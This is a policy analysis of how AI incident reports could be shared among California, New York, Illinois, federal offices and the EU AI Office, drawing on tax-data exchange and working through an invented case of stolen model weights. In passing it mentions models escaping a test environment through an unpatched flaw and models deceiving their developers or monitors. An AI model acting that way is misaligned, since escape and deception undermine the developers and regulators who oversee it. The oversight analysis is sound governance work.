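Leaving state laws in place protects the public if the federal rules turn out to be weak. A coalition of advocacy groups that includes ARI made this case in a September letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026). But a federal law could then increase the number of filings. After a death, a developer would owe a federal report as well as the four it already owes American offices. The July FRONTIER bill would have removed the state duties, leaving one American report. Under the current proposals, the states would have to designate the federal rule to get the same result.

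They may find this fairly easy, because the core elements of the state laws have already inspired a possible federal bill, according to CSIS. Congress should also require the new regulator to forward each report to the states within hours. Otherwise California could excuse developers from filing and then depend on a federal official's goodwill to learn about incidents at its own companies. The sponsors have time to add this, since any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

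### Comparing the possible first recipients

No existing office has everything the job requires. The table compares five candidates. The entry for a federal body assumes that Congress or an agency creates a reporting standard.

| First recipient | Power to collect reports | Power to forward them | Expertise | What the others would have to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Yes, within 15 days | To the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", at its discretion | Emergencies and cybersecurity | A later report than New York and Illinois now get |
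| New York's Department of Financial Services | From January 2027, within 72 hours | To other governmental entities, at its discretion | Financial and cybersecurity regulation | A New York regulator hears first about California companies |
| Shared state platform | Only on behalf of its members | Could deliver to all members at once | None of its own | An upload to the platform counts as a filing |
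| Federal body | Not yet | Depends on the new standard | CISA knows cyberattacks, and CAISI tests AI models | States rely on Washington to forward reports |
| European AI Office | Yes, within 2 to 15 days | To foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU | Supervises general-purpose models | American offices hear about American companies from Brussels |

Cal OES is the obvious choice by location because many of the largest developers are headquartered in California. But New York's law is more suitable, since a report that meets its 72-hour deadline will normally be on time in California, while one filed in California on the 15th day could be 12 days late in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that New York's regulator also has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act and almost a decade of experience regulating cybersecurity. However, the regulator's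 AI office only hired its first full-time employee in September.

Narayan offers a way to avoid choosing between them by proposing that states share confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. He is particularly concerned about models that developers run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products, before anyone outside the company can examine them. The platform could therefore also be useful for the summaries of internal risks that developers will have to submit to all three states. However, the recipients in California and Illinois are not financial regulators, so they would presumably need special access.

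Narayan argues that New York could do this without new legislation. That seems right for sharing, because New York's law already lets the state pass reports to other governmental entities. But it would not excuse a developer from filing in California or Illinois.

The states could go further with the same platform. SB 53 requires Cal OES to "establish a mechanism" for incident reports, but that section does not require California to run the mechanism alone. Cal OES could name the shared platform as its mechanism, and the other states' offices could probably do the same. The developer would upload one report, and the platform would deliver it to all four American offices simultaneously. No state would need to treat a filing elsewhere as its own, because each would receive the report directly.

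This would probably also survive a constitutional challenge. The US Constitution requires Congress to consent to some agreements between states, but in 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a compact for joint tax audits of companies even though Congress had never approved it. An agreement between California and the EU would be riskier, because the same clause covers foreign powers and the federal government guards its control of foreign policy. California would not need such an agreement if the developer also addressed its upload to the European AI Office and the office agreed to accept reports that way.

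Making the European AI Office the first recipient for everyone would work less well. It supervises these models directly, but under the Code of Practice it may not hear about a death for ten days, a week after New York's deadline. It also has no clear right to reports of minor injuries, or of models that deceive their developers without harming anyone. American legislators would probably also object to learning about an incident in San Francisco from a European regulator.

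A federal body would have a major advantage over the state offices because it could make agreements with foreign governments. CISA is a doubtful candidate. In September it had yet to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). Its new form, which Mascellino describes, sorts incidents into familiar kinds of cyberattack, such as malware and insider threats, and a model that deceives its own developer fits none of them well. CAISI or the proposed Commerce regulator would be more likely to understand such a report.

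For now, the shared platform looks like the best choice. Its members would still need a lead office for each incident, so that a developer handling an emergency doesn't get the same questions from four places. This could be the office in the state where the developer is headquartered, which everyone would know before an incident. A foreign developer with no headquarters in a member state could choose its lead office in advance, as a multinational group can choose a surrogate to file its country-by-country report.

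### When the home government would rather keep quiet

A government may be reluctant to pass on bad news about its own companies. Tax authorities have less reason to hold back, because the data they send mostly concern the savings of other countries' residents. An incident report could drive away an important local employer's foreign customers. California has subpoenaed and sued OpenAI, but a future governor might be more protective, and a federal government that saw its AI companies as strategic assets would have a stronger motive to withhold reports.

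Security is a more respectable reason for officials to withhold a report. SB 53 requires them to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security when they forward one. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the FBI might well ask Cal OES not to tell anyone abroad until agents had traced the thieves. That request could be sensible, even though European governments would want to know that someone might soon use the model against them.

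Most of these problems go away if the platform sends the report to every addressee at once, because the home authority then cannot delay it, edit it or forget to forward it. SB 53's warning about forwarding would not apply either, because the developer, not Cal OES, would be sending the report to the other offices. Under the IRS's Option 2 for FATCA, by contrast, the home authority reviews each file before the exchange service releases it. That is a reasonable precaution with yearly bank data, but in an AI channel it would let one government block reports to the others.

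The drawback is that more offices hold a sensitive report from the first hour. Members could agree on a narrow exception letting the home authority withhold parts of a report for security reasons, as long as it lets a short notice go out immediately. The notice would include the incident number, the developer's name, the time of discovery and a statement that parts of the report have been withheld. The home authority would then have a fixed period, perhaps seven days, to release the rest or explain why it could not.

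A right to ask the developer directly is a useful backup, but it depends on that notice. Once officials in Brussels have the incident's number, they can ask the company for the missing parts. Reviving the duty to file locally works in much the same way, and in an AI channel this could happen within hours of a missed delivery. Neither remedy helps if the home government has legally forbidden the company to speak. The other governments would then have to decide whether to restrict the model in their own territory knowing only that something serious had happened.

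A security exception would also invite abuse, because nobody outside the home government could easily check whether a claim was genuine. Publishing how often each member used the exception would help a little. If one government withheld parts of nine out of ten reports, its partners could reasonably tell developers to file directly with them again.

### Persuading governments to join

AI law has no equivalent of FATCA's withholding tax to get reluctant governments to cooperate. The EU can fine a developer that fails to report, and under the AI Act the Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model and fine it for refusing. But a developer that files in Brussels as required doesn't risk these penalties even if California refuses to forward any reports, so they put almost no pressure on governments.

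Local filing gives governments only a weak reason to join. If California stayed out, developers would keep filing with every office, as they do now. That is a fair default because nobody loses information. If legislators widened the definitions and developers had to report many incidents a year, filing everywhere would become a serious nuisance, and companies might lobby for a single channel. They probably won't if they only have to file a handful of short reports a year.

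Information is a better inducement, especially for governments with few developers of their own. It may also appeal to California, which currently has no right to a report about a theft of model weights that has hurt nobody. A member could offer to share such reports only with governments that share theirs. It should make an exception for incidents that put lives at risk, because withholding an urgent warning would mostly hurt people who had no say in their government's decision not to share.

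Conditions on market access would be much stronger. A country could refuse to let a developer sell a model there unless the developer's home government had joined the channel. But this would punish a developer for something it cannot control, and governments might see it as a trade barrier and retaliate. Placing the condition on the developer would be fairer. If the MONITOR Act became law, for example, the federal regulator could refuse to approve a model unless its developer agreed to report incidents and let the regulator share the reports with every member. A Chinese developer that wanted American customers would have to agree too, whether or not China joined.

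Chinese law might forbid the developer to send such information abroad. The company would then have to break Chinese law or give up the American market, a conflict much like the one that led governments to negotiate the FATCA agreements. A market-access condition might push governments to negotiate in the same way, but only if the market was too large for developers to give up, which probably limits the tactic to the United States and the EU.

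## Keeping forwarded reports confidential

A developer that sends one report to several offices has to trust all of them. If a model escaped through an unpatched software flaw, the full report may explain how to exploit the flaw, and a leak from the least careful office would make those instructions public. Tax authorities have handled the same kind of risk for years, with one serious failure.

### Secrecy, tax use and checks on the recipient

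Article 3(7) of *Model 1A IGA Reciprocal, Preexisting TIEA or DTC* applies the confidentiality rules of the underlying tax treaty to everything the two governments exchange. If that treaty is the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, the receiving country must keep the information secret, as International Tax Review's *Bulgaria* explains. It may show the information to officials and courts that deal with tax, but it needs the sending country's permission to pass it to a third country. The IRS must therefore keep the record of the American saver in Leeds secret when it receives it from HMRC.

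The treaty also limits what the recipient may do with the data. Under the agreement, the information must be used "solely for tax purposes", so the IRS may not simply hand the saver's record to detectives investigating a burglary.

These promises do little to protect data if the recipient's computers are insecure. Article 3(8) therefore requires each authority to notify the other in writing once it is satisfied with the other's safeguards and with its ability to exchange data reliably. Under Article 3(9), the duty to exchange normally begins on the date of the later notice. If HMRC sent its notice in March and the IRS in July, both would have to start in July. An exception favours the United States. If HMRC is satisfied in March but the IRS needs more time to check Britain's systems, Britain's duty still begins in March, and the IRS receives data before it has to send any.

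The CRS has more than a hundred participants, too many for each authority to inspect all the others. The Global Forum therefore assesses each jurisdiction on behalf of everyone, both before the jurisdiction receives any data and after exchanges have begun. Some jurisdictions have to carry out an action plan before they receive data, according to the OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019).

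These checks can take years. Ukraine's began in 2019 and ended with an approved report on 26 June 2024, according to the State Tax Service of Ukraine. The exchange agreement took effect for Ukraine two days later. The checks also prevent a fair number of countries from receiving data. In one yearly round, Switzerland received data from 101 countries but sent none to 27 of them, in 14 cases because the country did not yet meet the confidentiality requirements, according to the Swiss Federal Tax Administration's *AEOI exchange of information with 101 countries*.

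Half a dozen AI offices could check one another much faster. Officials from two of them could spend a few days at a third, checking who can open reports and where the office stores them. They should do this before the first report arrives, especially at an office as new as New York's.

### The Bulgarian breach

On 15 July 2019 Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency discovered that hackers had copied about 3 percent of its databases. The data covered about 4 million living and 1.1 million dead Bulgarians, according to Tax Notes, and included tax returns, identity numbers and addresses. The hackers also took records that other countries had sent under the CRS and EU tax rules, which made this the first breach of CRS data.

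The foreign share of the breach was small. Canada said it affected only a few people with accounts in Canada or Bulgaria and ties to the other country. New Zealand's records contained only names, addresses, birth dates and tax numbers, with no financial details, according to Inland Revenue's *Bulgarian data breach information*. New Zealand wrote to each person affected. Bulgaria built a basic website where people could check whether they were affected but not what the hackers had taken, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Accountability for Bulgaria's Personal Data Leak*.

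Belgium stopped sending data to Bulgaria at once, and Germany suspended exchanges of income tax and VAT data. The Global Forum suspended every participant's duty to send data to Bulgaria and had a team of security experts there for more than a month. Swiss law required a formal government decision, which came on 20 September, just before the data for 2018 were due to be sent. Switzerland would resume only when the Global Forum had validated Bulgaria's repairs, according to the State Secretariat for International Finance's *Switzerland suspends AEOI with Bulgaria* (2019).

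Bulgaria's data protection regulator fined the agency €2.6 million for inadequate security. Enforcement Tracker's *National Revenue Agency* says about 6 million people were affected, which makes the fine roughly 43 cents per person. Bulgarian National Radio's *National Revenue Agency will have to pay a EUR 2.6 million fine* reported that a Sofia court later confirmed the fine, subject to appeal. A fine on a tax agency ultimately comes out of public money, so the loss of foreign data was probably the heavier penalty.

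That loss lasted about five years. IRAS's *List of Reportable Jurisdictions for 2017* (2025), which Singapore's tax authority publishes for its banks, includes Bulgaria for 2017 and 2018, omits it for 2019 to 2022, and includes it again for 2023. The British Virgin Islands also restored Bulgaria to its list for 2023, according to Mondaq's *BVI ITA publishes its lists of CRS participating jurisdictions and reportable jurisdictions* (2024). Data for 2023 were due by the end of September 2024.

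Bulgaria kept sending data in the meantime. From December 2019 it supplied country-by-country reports on multinational groups without receiving any in return, according to Diacron Group's *Interim measures for non-reciprocal status for automatic exchange of CbC reports* (2020). In a 2022 review, the OECD recorded no complaints from partners about the timeliness of Bulgaria's account data. In November 2024 Bulgaria's deputy prime minister opened a Global Forum panel on confidentiality, the Bulgarian Ministry of Finance reported.

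By November 2025, the Global Forum had used the same power again, blocking transmission of data while it investigated a possible security incident in Curaçao, according to the State Secretariat for International Finance's *Country-by-country reports* (2025).

An office that leaks reports can still supply them, so an AI channel should keep accepting its reports, as Bulgaria's partners did. But the other members should not stop sending it information completely. Bulgaria could collect unpaid tax later, but an AI office cut off for five years might miss a warning about a model out of control in its own territory. Its partners could withhold full reports and still telephone with a short notice of any immediate danger.

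The hackers got in through the agency's own systems, not the OECD's transmission system, so encrypting files in transit made no difference. This is a reason to let officials read AI incident reports on a shared platform without downloading them, although the platform would then become a more attractive target. Fast notification also matters more for AI reports than for tax data, because a developer that learns of a leak within hours may be able to fix the reported weakness before anyone exploits it, whereas New Zealand's taxpayers could not change their birth dates.

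### The Belgian dispute over FATCA

Sending data can also be unlawful even if it reaches the right office securely. "Accidental Americans", who have US citizenship, often because they were born in the US, but have spent nearly all their lives elsewhere, make this complaint. In December 2020 one of them and an association of accidental Americans in Belgium complained to the Belgian Data Protection Authority about the finance ministry, which forwards Belgian banks' reports to the IRS.

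In May 2023 the regulator agreed with them and prohibited the transfers of Belgian accidental Americans' data. It found the transfers disproportionate because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows an authority to process only the personal data it needs for a defined purpose, and the ministry was sending records about people nobody suspected of evading tax. The regulator also found that the FATCA agreement lacked the safeguards the GDPR requires when personal data leave the EU.

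The ministry's defence relied on Article 96 of the GDPR, which keeps international agreements in force if governments concluded them before 24 May 2016 and they complied with the EU law of that time. Belgium had signed its FATCA agreement in 2014. The regulator replied that the agreement had not complied with the earlier law either, because the 1995 data protection directive contained much the same principles.

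The Market Court in Brussels, which hears appeals against regulators, annulled the decision in December 2023 because the regulator had not given adequate reasons. That left open whether the transfers were lawful. In April 2025 the regulator again found that they broke the GDPR, but this time it gave the ministry a year to bring them into line instead of prohibiting them. That deadline passed in April 2026, and it is unclear whether the ministry had complied by late 2026. France's highest administrative court, by contrast, rejected a similar challenge in 2019 and found the French agreement's safeguards sufficient.

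The proportionality argument is hard to settle in the abstract. A tax authority cannot send only the records of evaders, because it needs the records to find out who they are, and the Danish study suggests that systematic reporting recovers a great deal of tax. But it is hard to call a transfer necessary when the recipient uses the data as little as the IRS has. After the Bulgarian breach, John Harrington, a tax lawyer at Dentons, told Tax Notes that tax agencies collect a lot of data they don't know what to do with, but that hackers do know how to use it.

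After a serious attack on the French tax system, Mishcon de Reya's *Renewed security concerns relating to OECD bulk collection of data (CRS/BO)* (2026) asked the OECD for an independent security audit and a temporary moratorium on exchange in the meantime. The audit seems reasonable, but a moratorium would give tax evaders a guaranteed gap in reporting. The firm has long campaigned against the system, so it would probably welcome that gap more than most governments would.

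AI incident reports should pass a proportionality test more easily, because each one concerns something that has already gone wrong. They may still contain personal data, since the EU asks for a model's inputs and outputs as part of the root cause analysis, and those can include users' private conversations. A new agreement to send such material from the EU to California could not rely on Article 96 of the GDPR, so it would have to comply with the rest of the regulation from the start. The easiest way is to leave names and conversations out of forwarded reports unless the recipient needs them to help someone.

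### What an AI incident report could give away

The four items that the American states require would reveal little if they leaked, but a leak of a more useful report would be more dangerous. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still needed to know after the Hugging Face break-in, including how OpenAI had built the isolated environment, what instructions and incentives it had given the models, how the safeguards differed from those on its public products, and when it planned to restart testing. Regulators need those answers to judge whether the same thing could happen again. But a competitor could use them to learn how OpenAI tests its models, and a spy could learn when a powerful model would next be running with its safeguards off.

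The models had also used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. The software's maker needs to know about the flaw immediately, and its other customers may too. An official in a distant country who cannot fix it probably doesn't need the details until a patch is available.

Developers may put more in writing if their reports are kept confidential. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It ranked trusted systems for sharing incident reports and threat intelligence second in importance among AI security measures, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

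### Public-records laws and sharing in the three states

California explicitly exempts critical safety incident reports from its Public Records Act, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The exemption also covers developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and reports from employees who raise concerns. But it applies only to California's records law, so a copy sent to New York or Illinois comes under that state's law.

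New York's general records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information that, if disclosed, would endanger the computer security of the company that shared it. Illinois exempts confidential business information whose release would cause competitive harm. General exceptions like these are easier to dispute than an exemption that names the reports, because an official may have to justify each deletion to a journalist or a court. They also fit some reports poorly, since an account of how a model deceived its monitors might be dangerous to publish without being a trade secret.

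Exchanged tax data stays confidential because a treaty binds the recipient. An arrangement between state offices does not have that force and cannot override an office's duty to disclose under a records statute. Each member legislature should therefore exempt reports received from other members from disclosure, in the same terms as reports filed directly.

New York's power to share is also broader than California's, which does not mention the summaries of risks from internal use. California's law instead requires Cal OES to take "all necessary precautions" so that only staff with a specific need to know can access reports related to internal use. Read literally, this requirement could also cover an incident report about a model that the developer was using only internally, which would complicate sharing in a case like the Hugging Face break-in.

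Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information that matters for national security. They give the example of a report kept within an Illinois state agency that may lack the expertise to act on it. However, developers may write less candid assessments if they expect them to circulate widely. A reasonable compromise would let a state share an internal-use summary only with a named federal testing body and the other states that already receive one. Even without new sharing powers, a developer could send its summary to all three states through the shared platform.

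### What Article 78 allows

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. They may ask only for data they strictly need and must delete data they no longer need. Article 78(5) allows them to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU when necessary and when a confidentiality arrangement guarantees adequate protection.

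So the European AI Office could tell American officials about a theft of model weights that the developer did not have to report to any state. Arnold and Llerena argue that the United States should accept this offer because the EU will soon hold information useful for American security.

Article 78 has two weaknesses as a basis for a report-once channel. First, it permits sharing but doesn't require it, so California could not safely rely on it alone to excuse a developer from filing. Second, it is unclear which American offices qualify and who must make the arrangement. New York's Department of Financial Services is clearly a regulatory authority, but an emergency office like Cal OES might not be. The text could also be read as requiring an arrangement with the country, which would put the federal government in charge, or only with the authority concerned. The Commission could remove much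 of this doubt by publishing a model arrangement that says which kinds of office may sign it.

### How much each office should see

Sending a core report with a separate annex seems safer than sending everyone the full report, provided the core always states that the annex exists and what kind of material it contains. If every addressee held a complete copy, one break-in like Bulgaria's would expose everything. The full report would, however, let recipients judge the incident for themselves and prevent a developer from hiding an embarrassing fact by calling it sensitive.

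| Information | Who receives it first | When others may see it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, the harm, and whether the model is under control | Every addressee | Immediately |
| How to exploit an unfixed weakness | The lead office and whoever can fix it | After the repair, or earlier if they are exposed to it |
| Design of the developer's security and tests | The lead office | On a written request that gives a reason |
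| Names of victims and staff, and users' conversations | An office that needs them to protect or contact someone | With names and identifying details removed |

The European AI Office would still receive the evidence and root cause that its own rules require, so the annex would mostly limit copies among the other offices. Developers would have an incentive to put too much in the annex. An office that thought a passage belonged in the core could ask the lead office to move it, and the lead office would have to decide within a day or two.

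A recipient should need permission from the office that supplied a report before passing it on, as tax authorities do. In California, Cal OES would agree not to send a European report to the Legislature without asking Brussels, even though it has the power to do so. The recipient should not need permission when someone's life is in danger, but it should report afterwards what it shared and with whom.

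It is harder to settle how offices may use forwarded reports in enforcement. Banning their use to impose penalties would encourage developers to be candid, but New York's regulator would then insist on its own filing. The agreement could let each office use a forwarded report exactly as it could have used one filed with it directly. If Illinois law did not require developers to report a stolen model, Illinois could use the European report to protect its residents but would have to gather its own evidence before suing. Developers may still word their reports cautiously, especially after California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

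Access logs are comparatively easy to keep. With six authorised readers in each of five offices, 30 people could open a report. If the platform recorded every viewing and marked each copy with the reader's name, investigators would have a starting point after a leak, and the developer could learn which passages had probably leaked. Reviewers could also see when nobody in an office had opened a report.

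### What the public should learn

Tax secrecy can last indefinitely because the public has little interest in one person's account balance. People have a much stronger claim to know when a company has lost control of a model, but under current law they may not learn whether the company filed a report.

California's anonymised yearly summary will not help much, because it must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. There are so few frontier developers that a summary detailed enough to be useful will often reveal which company it describes, so officials will be tempted to publish little more than a count of incidents.

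Openness supports outside analysis as well as accountability. Arnold and Llerena point out that after the Hugging Face break-in, much of the best analysis came from people outside government, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors, who worked from the facts the companies had published. They also worry that companies that disclose information voluntarily attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Keeping every company's reports confidential would remove that unfairness, but publishing them all would do so too, while also informing the public.

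Delaying full publication would deal with most of the danger. The lead office could publish the developer's name, the date and a short description within 30 days, and a fuller account once the developer had fixed the weakness. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days before they publish a flaw, and that could be the default here. An office that wanted longer would have to give its reasons to the other members and renew the request every three months. Companies exposed to the same flaw should get a private warning as soon as they can act on it, without waiting for publication, even if the warning leaves out whose model found the flaw.

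## One incident followed through separate filings and through a shared channel

The case in this section is invented. A large developer headquartered in California offers a frontier model in New York, Illinois and the EU, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Thieves copy the model's weights and use the copy to switch off the safety controls on a machine in a Belgian factory, where a worker dies. The developer learns of the theft and the death at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027. The police have already seized what they believe is the only copy, so no imminent danger remains. The developer finishes its corrective measures on 10 May.

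### Eight separate filings

Because the theft led to a death, it is a critical safety incident in all three states. In the EU, both the theft and the death count as serious incidents. If the developer uses all the time it has, it files on these dates:

| Latest date | Recipient and report | Filings |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | New York's Department of Financial Services | 1 |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | 2 |
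| Saturday 6 March | European AI Office, initial report | 1 |
| Tuesday 16 March | Cal OES in California | 1 |
| Saturday 3 April | European AI Office, first interim report | 1 |
| Saturday 1 May | European AI Office, second interim report | 1 |
| Friday 9 July | European AI Office, final report | 1 |

That makes eight filings if Illinois requires two, or seven if it requires one. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires a report "to the Agency and the Attorney General", which suggests two, but it also requires the agency to set up a single reporting mechanism in consultation with the attorney general, so one upload may reach both offices.

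It is also unclear whether one EU report can cover both harms. The theft has to be reported by 6 March, but the death on its own would not have to be reported until 11 March. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the Code, lets developers group "similar" incidents, but a theft and a fatal accident are not obviously similar. The developer could more plausibly argue that the two harms are part of a single incident, since the report has to describe the whole chain of events and the resulting harm. If the AI Office disagreed, it could expect a separate report on the death. The Code also mentions national authorities "as applicable", so the Belgian authorities might want a copy too.

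The developer has some influence over how many interim reports it owes, because under the Code an incident is resolved once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. If that work had lasted until June, the developer would have owed a third interim report on 29 May.

New York's ambiguous starting point makes no difference here, because the developer learned the facts and could confirm the incident at the same moment.

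A federal reporting standard might not reduce the total either. Illinois can designate one only if the standard also requires independent audits, a condition that California and New York don't impose. Suppose CAISI, the federal testing body, issued guidance that covered only incident reports, and California and New York designated it. The developer would file with CAISI instead of Cal OES, send New York its copy, and still owe two reports in Illinois and four in the EU, which again makes eight.

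### Four filings through one channel

Suppose the American offices and the European AI Office all accept reports through the shared platform that the states could build. Because each upload goes to every office, the developer files four times: one initial report, two updates and one final report.

The developer avoids the four American filings but would owe the other four to the EU in any case. All of the saving comes in the first 15 days, when the developer's lawyers and engineers are likely to be busiest.

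If the developer uploads its initial report at 09:00 on Wednesday 3 March, the AI Office receives it three days before the EU deadline. The developer may not yet have all the details the EU wants, but the Code lets it record what it doesn't know. Filing early also makes the interim reports due earlier, on 31 March and 28 April. The final report is still due on 9 July.

The American offices would receive more through the shared channel than they can demand today. All three states make amended reports optional, so under separate filing their offices might receive nothing after the first report. Through the channel they would get both updates and the final report, with almost no extra work for the developer.

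Direct delivery also helps keep reports confidential. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) exempts critical safety incident reports submitted to the state's AI office from public-records requests, and Illinois similarly exempts reports submitted to its two offices. A developer that addresses its upload to each office could rely on those exemptions. If Cal OES forwarded a copy instead, it would be less clear that the developer had "submitted" the report in New York or Illinois.

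### How long forwarding can take

A platform that delivers at once avoids most timing problems. They arise if the developer files only with Cal OES, which then has to forward the report. Suppose the other states accept a forwarded report but their deadlines keep running until it arrives. Then:

developer's time + forwarding time ≤ 72 hours

The developer's time runs from 09:00 on Monday, when the developer learned of the incident, until it files the report. The forwarding time runs from that filing until the last office with a 72-hour deadline receives the report.

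CISA made the same calculation in its 2024 draft rule on cyber incidents. The 24 hours that agencies have to forward a report count towards the 72-hour limit. If another federal agency requires a report within 36 hours, that agency has 36 more to pass it to CISA. If it allows companies 72 hours, it has to share the report instantly. A defence contractor that took all 72 hours to tell the Department of Defense would avoid a second filing only if CISA received the report at the same moment.

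The table applies the formula to the invented case.

| Developer files after | Forwarding takes | New York and Illinois receive it | Within 72 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 12 hours | Wednesday, 21:00 | Yes, with 12 hours to spare |
| 48 hours | 30 hours | Thursday, 15:00 | No, 6 hours late |
| 72 hours | Almost no time | Thursday, 09:00 | Yes, just |
| 72 hours | 30 hours | Friday, 15:00 | No, 30 hours late |

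A delay of 30 hours would hardly matter in tax reporting, where data can take 21 months to arrive. In incident reporting, the same delay by an office in Sacramento would put the developer in breach of two state laws. A cautious developer would therefore also file directly with every office, so the channel would save it no work.

A common starting point for deadlines also matters. CISA notes that a 24-hour deadline counted from confirmation of an incident can end later than a 72-hour deadline counted from a reasonable belief that one occurred, because confirmation may take days or weeks.

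Under a different rule, the first filing would count as a filing in every state. The developer would have met its duty everywhere on Wednesday morning, however long Cal OES took to forward the report. This is fairer to the developer, but it removes the pressure to deliver the report on time. In the last row of the table, the developer would have done nothing wrong even though New York and Illinois would receive the report more than a day late. If a filing within California's 15 days were enough, they might not receive it until 16 March.

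The rule would therefore need to stop the other clocks only if the developer files within 72 hours, and to give the home authority its own short deadline for forwarding the filing, perhaps an hour. Each would then be responsible for the step it controls. But New York and Illinois would probably have to change their laws, since both statutes impose their duties in addition to those under other laws. The shared platform would probably avoid this problem.

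### Four failures and how to catch them

Recipients can't easily notice late forwarding because they don't know a report exists. The developer knows it filed, so every office should send it an automatic receipt. If the developer files on Wednesday at 09:00 and has not received every receipt by 21:00, the system should alert both the developer and Cal OES. The developer would then have 12 hours to send the report directly and still meet the 72-hour deadline. Its original upload should protect it from penalties in the meantime, and the log would show where the report had stopped.

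A filter could also keep the report from offices that should receive it. Suppose the routing software finds only Belgium in the field for affected places and sends the report to the European AI Office alone. That would be a mistake, because none of the state laws requires the harm to occur within the state. The error would be hard to notice, since the European AI Office would receive the report as expected and the American offices would not know it existed.

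The developer could catch the mistake if the platform listed the recipients before the developer confirmed the upload. But a developer that wrongly believed it didn't have to report to the states would see no problem with the list. Every office should therefore get a short notice of each new incident, with its number and the offices that received the report, so that an official in Albany or Springfield could ask for the full report. As with the routing flags, software should never remove a recipient that the developer has chosen.

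The third failure is a correction that does not reach everyone. Suppose on Friday 12 March the developer discovers that the thieves made a second copy of the weights. It uploads a new version of its report, but New York's system rejects the file, so officials there still believe the police have the only copy.

If each receipt includes a version number, the platform can show that New York has version 1 while every other office has version 2. The platform should then resend the whole current report, and a duty officer should telephone New York, because the outdated copy may put people in danger. The correction should stay open until every office has confirmed it. The agreement must also explicitly cover corrections. Under CISA's draft rule, a company that reports to another agency is excused from sending CISA its updates only if the agreement between the two agencies specifically covers them.

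Even with this failure, the channel would probably work better than separate filing. Under separate filing, if the second copy put someone in imminent danger, the states' 24-hour rule might require the developer to tell only the police. The developer could leave its reports to the three states uncorrected, and the European AI Office might not learn of the second copy until the interim report in April.

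An outage is easier to see, because the upload fails or the website doesn't load. But a failure of the shared platform blocks every report at once, whereas if New York's portal fails today, the developer can still file in Illinois and California.

After an hour without success, the developer should send its initial report to each office by a backup route, such as an encrypted email address that the offices have published in advance. Each copy should carry the same incident number. The developer would then make five initial filings instead of one. With the two updates and the final report, it would file eight times, so even with an outage it would file no more often than under the separate rules.

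The platform could also fail without anyone noticing, by accepting the upload but delivering nothing. A receipt from the platform wouldn't prove delivery, so receipts have to come from the offices themselves.

### What four fewer filings are worth

The shared channel would save only four filings per incident, and such incidents would be rare. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. If there are 15, and each has an incident like this one every ten years, the industry would have 1.5 incidents a year and the channel would save it six short filings. Building a secure platform and negotiating an agreement would almost certainly cost more than this saves.

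Cyber reporting is very different. Poireault put the number of companies that CIRCIA will cover at about 316,000. If 1 percent of them had one reportable attack a year, CISA would receive 3,160 reports, and excusing a tenth of the companies that reported from a second filing would eliminate 316 filings. CISA may receive too many reports. Several participants at its public meetings feared that the proposed rule would inundate it with low-value information, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026).

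A shared channel would spare AI developers more filings if the states asked for more follow-up. New York's regulator can already consider requiring further information after an incident. If New York copied the EU's schedule of updates and final reports, the invented case would take 11 separate filings instead of eight. If California and both Illinois offices did the same, it would take 20. Reporting through the channel would still take four. So it may make sense to agree on the rules for a channel now and wait to build anything elaborate until the number of reports justifies it.

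Low volume makes the channel harder to trust as well as to justify. At 1.5 incidents a year, it would carry reports of only 15 incidents in a decade. Even if all 15 initial reports arrived on time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Monthly tests with invented incidents would add 120 trials in that decade. If those all succeeded too, the upper limit would fall to about 2 percent. The tests would also give new staff practice, since an official could easily spend a year in one of these offices without seeing a real report.

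A better reason for a channel is that some offices would hear sooner. If the developer files on 3 March, California learns of the death 13 days before its own deadline. But California could get nearly all of that benefit without a channel by shortening its deadline to 72 hours. The extra days may not matter much here, because the police have seized the copy they know about. Officials could still use the time to warn other developers with the same weakness, if the report described it well enough.

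Speed would matter far more if the developer had known about the theft earlier. Suppose that on Monday 1 February, four weeks before the worker died, it discovered that someone had copied the weights. It would have had to tell the European AI Office by 6 February. It would not have had to report to the American states until the theft injured someone, and New York and Illinois might not have heard of it before 4 March.

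If a shared channel had carried reports of thefts, the report would have reached them by 6 February, 23 days before the developer learned of the death. They could have helped look for the copy or warned factories about it, though nobody can say whether that would have saved the worker. The developer would have filed one initial report in February with or without the channel, so if we counted only saved filings, we would give that warning no value.
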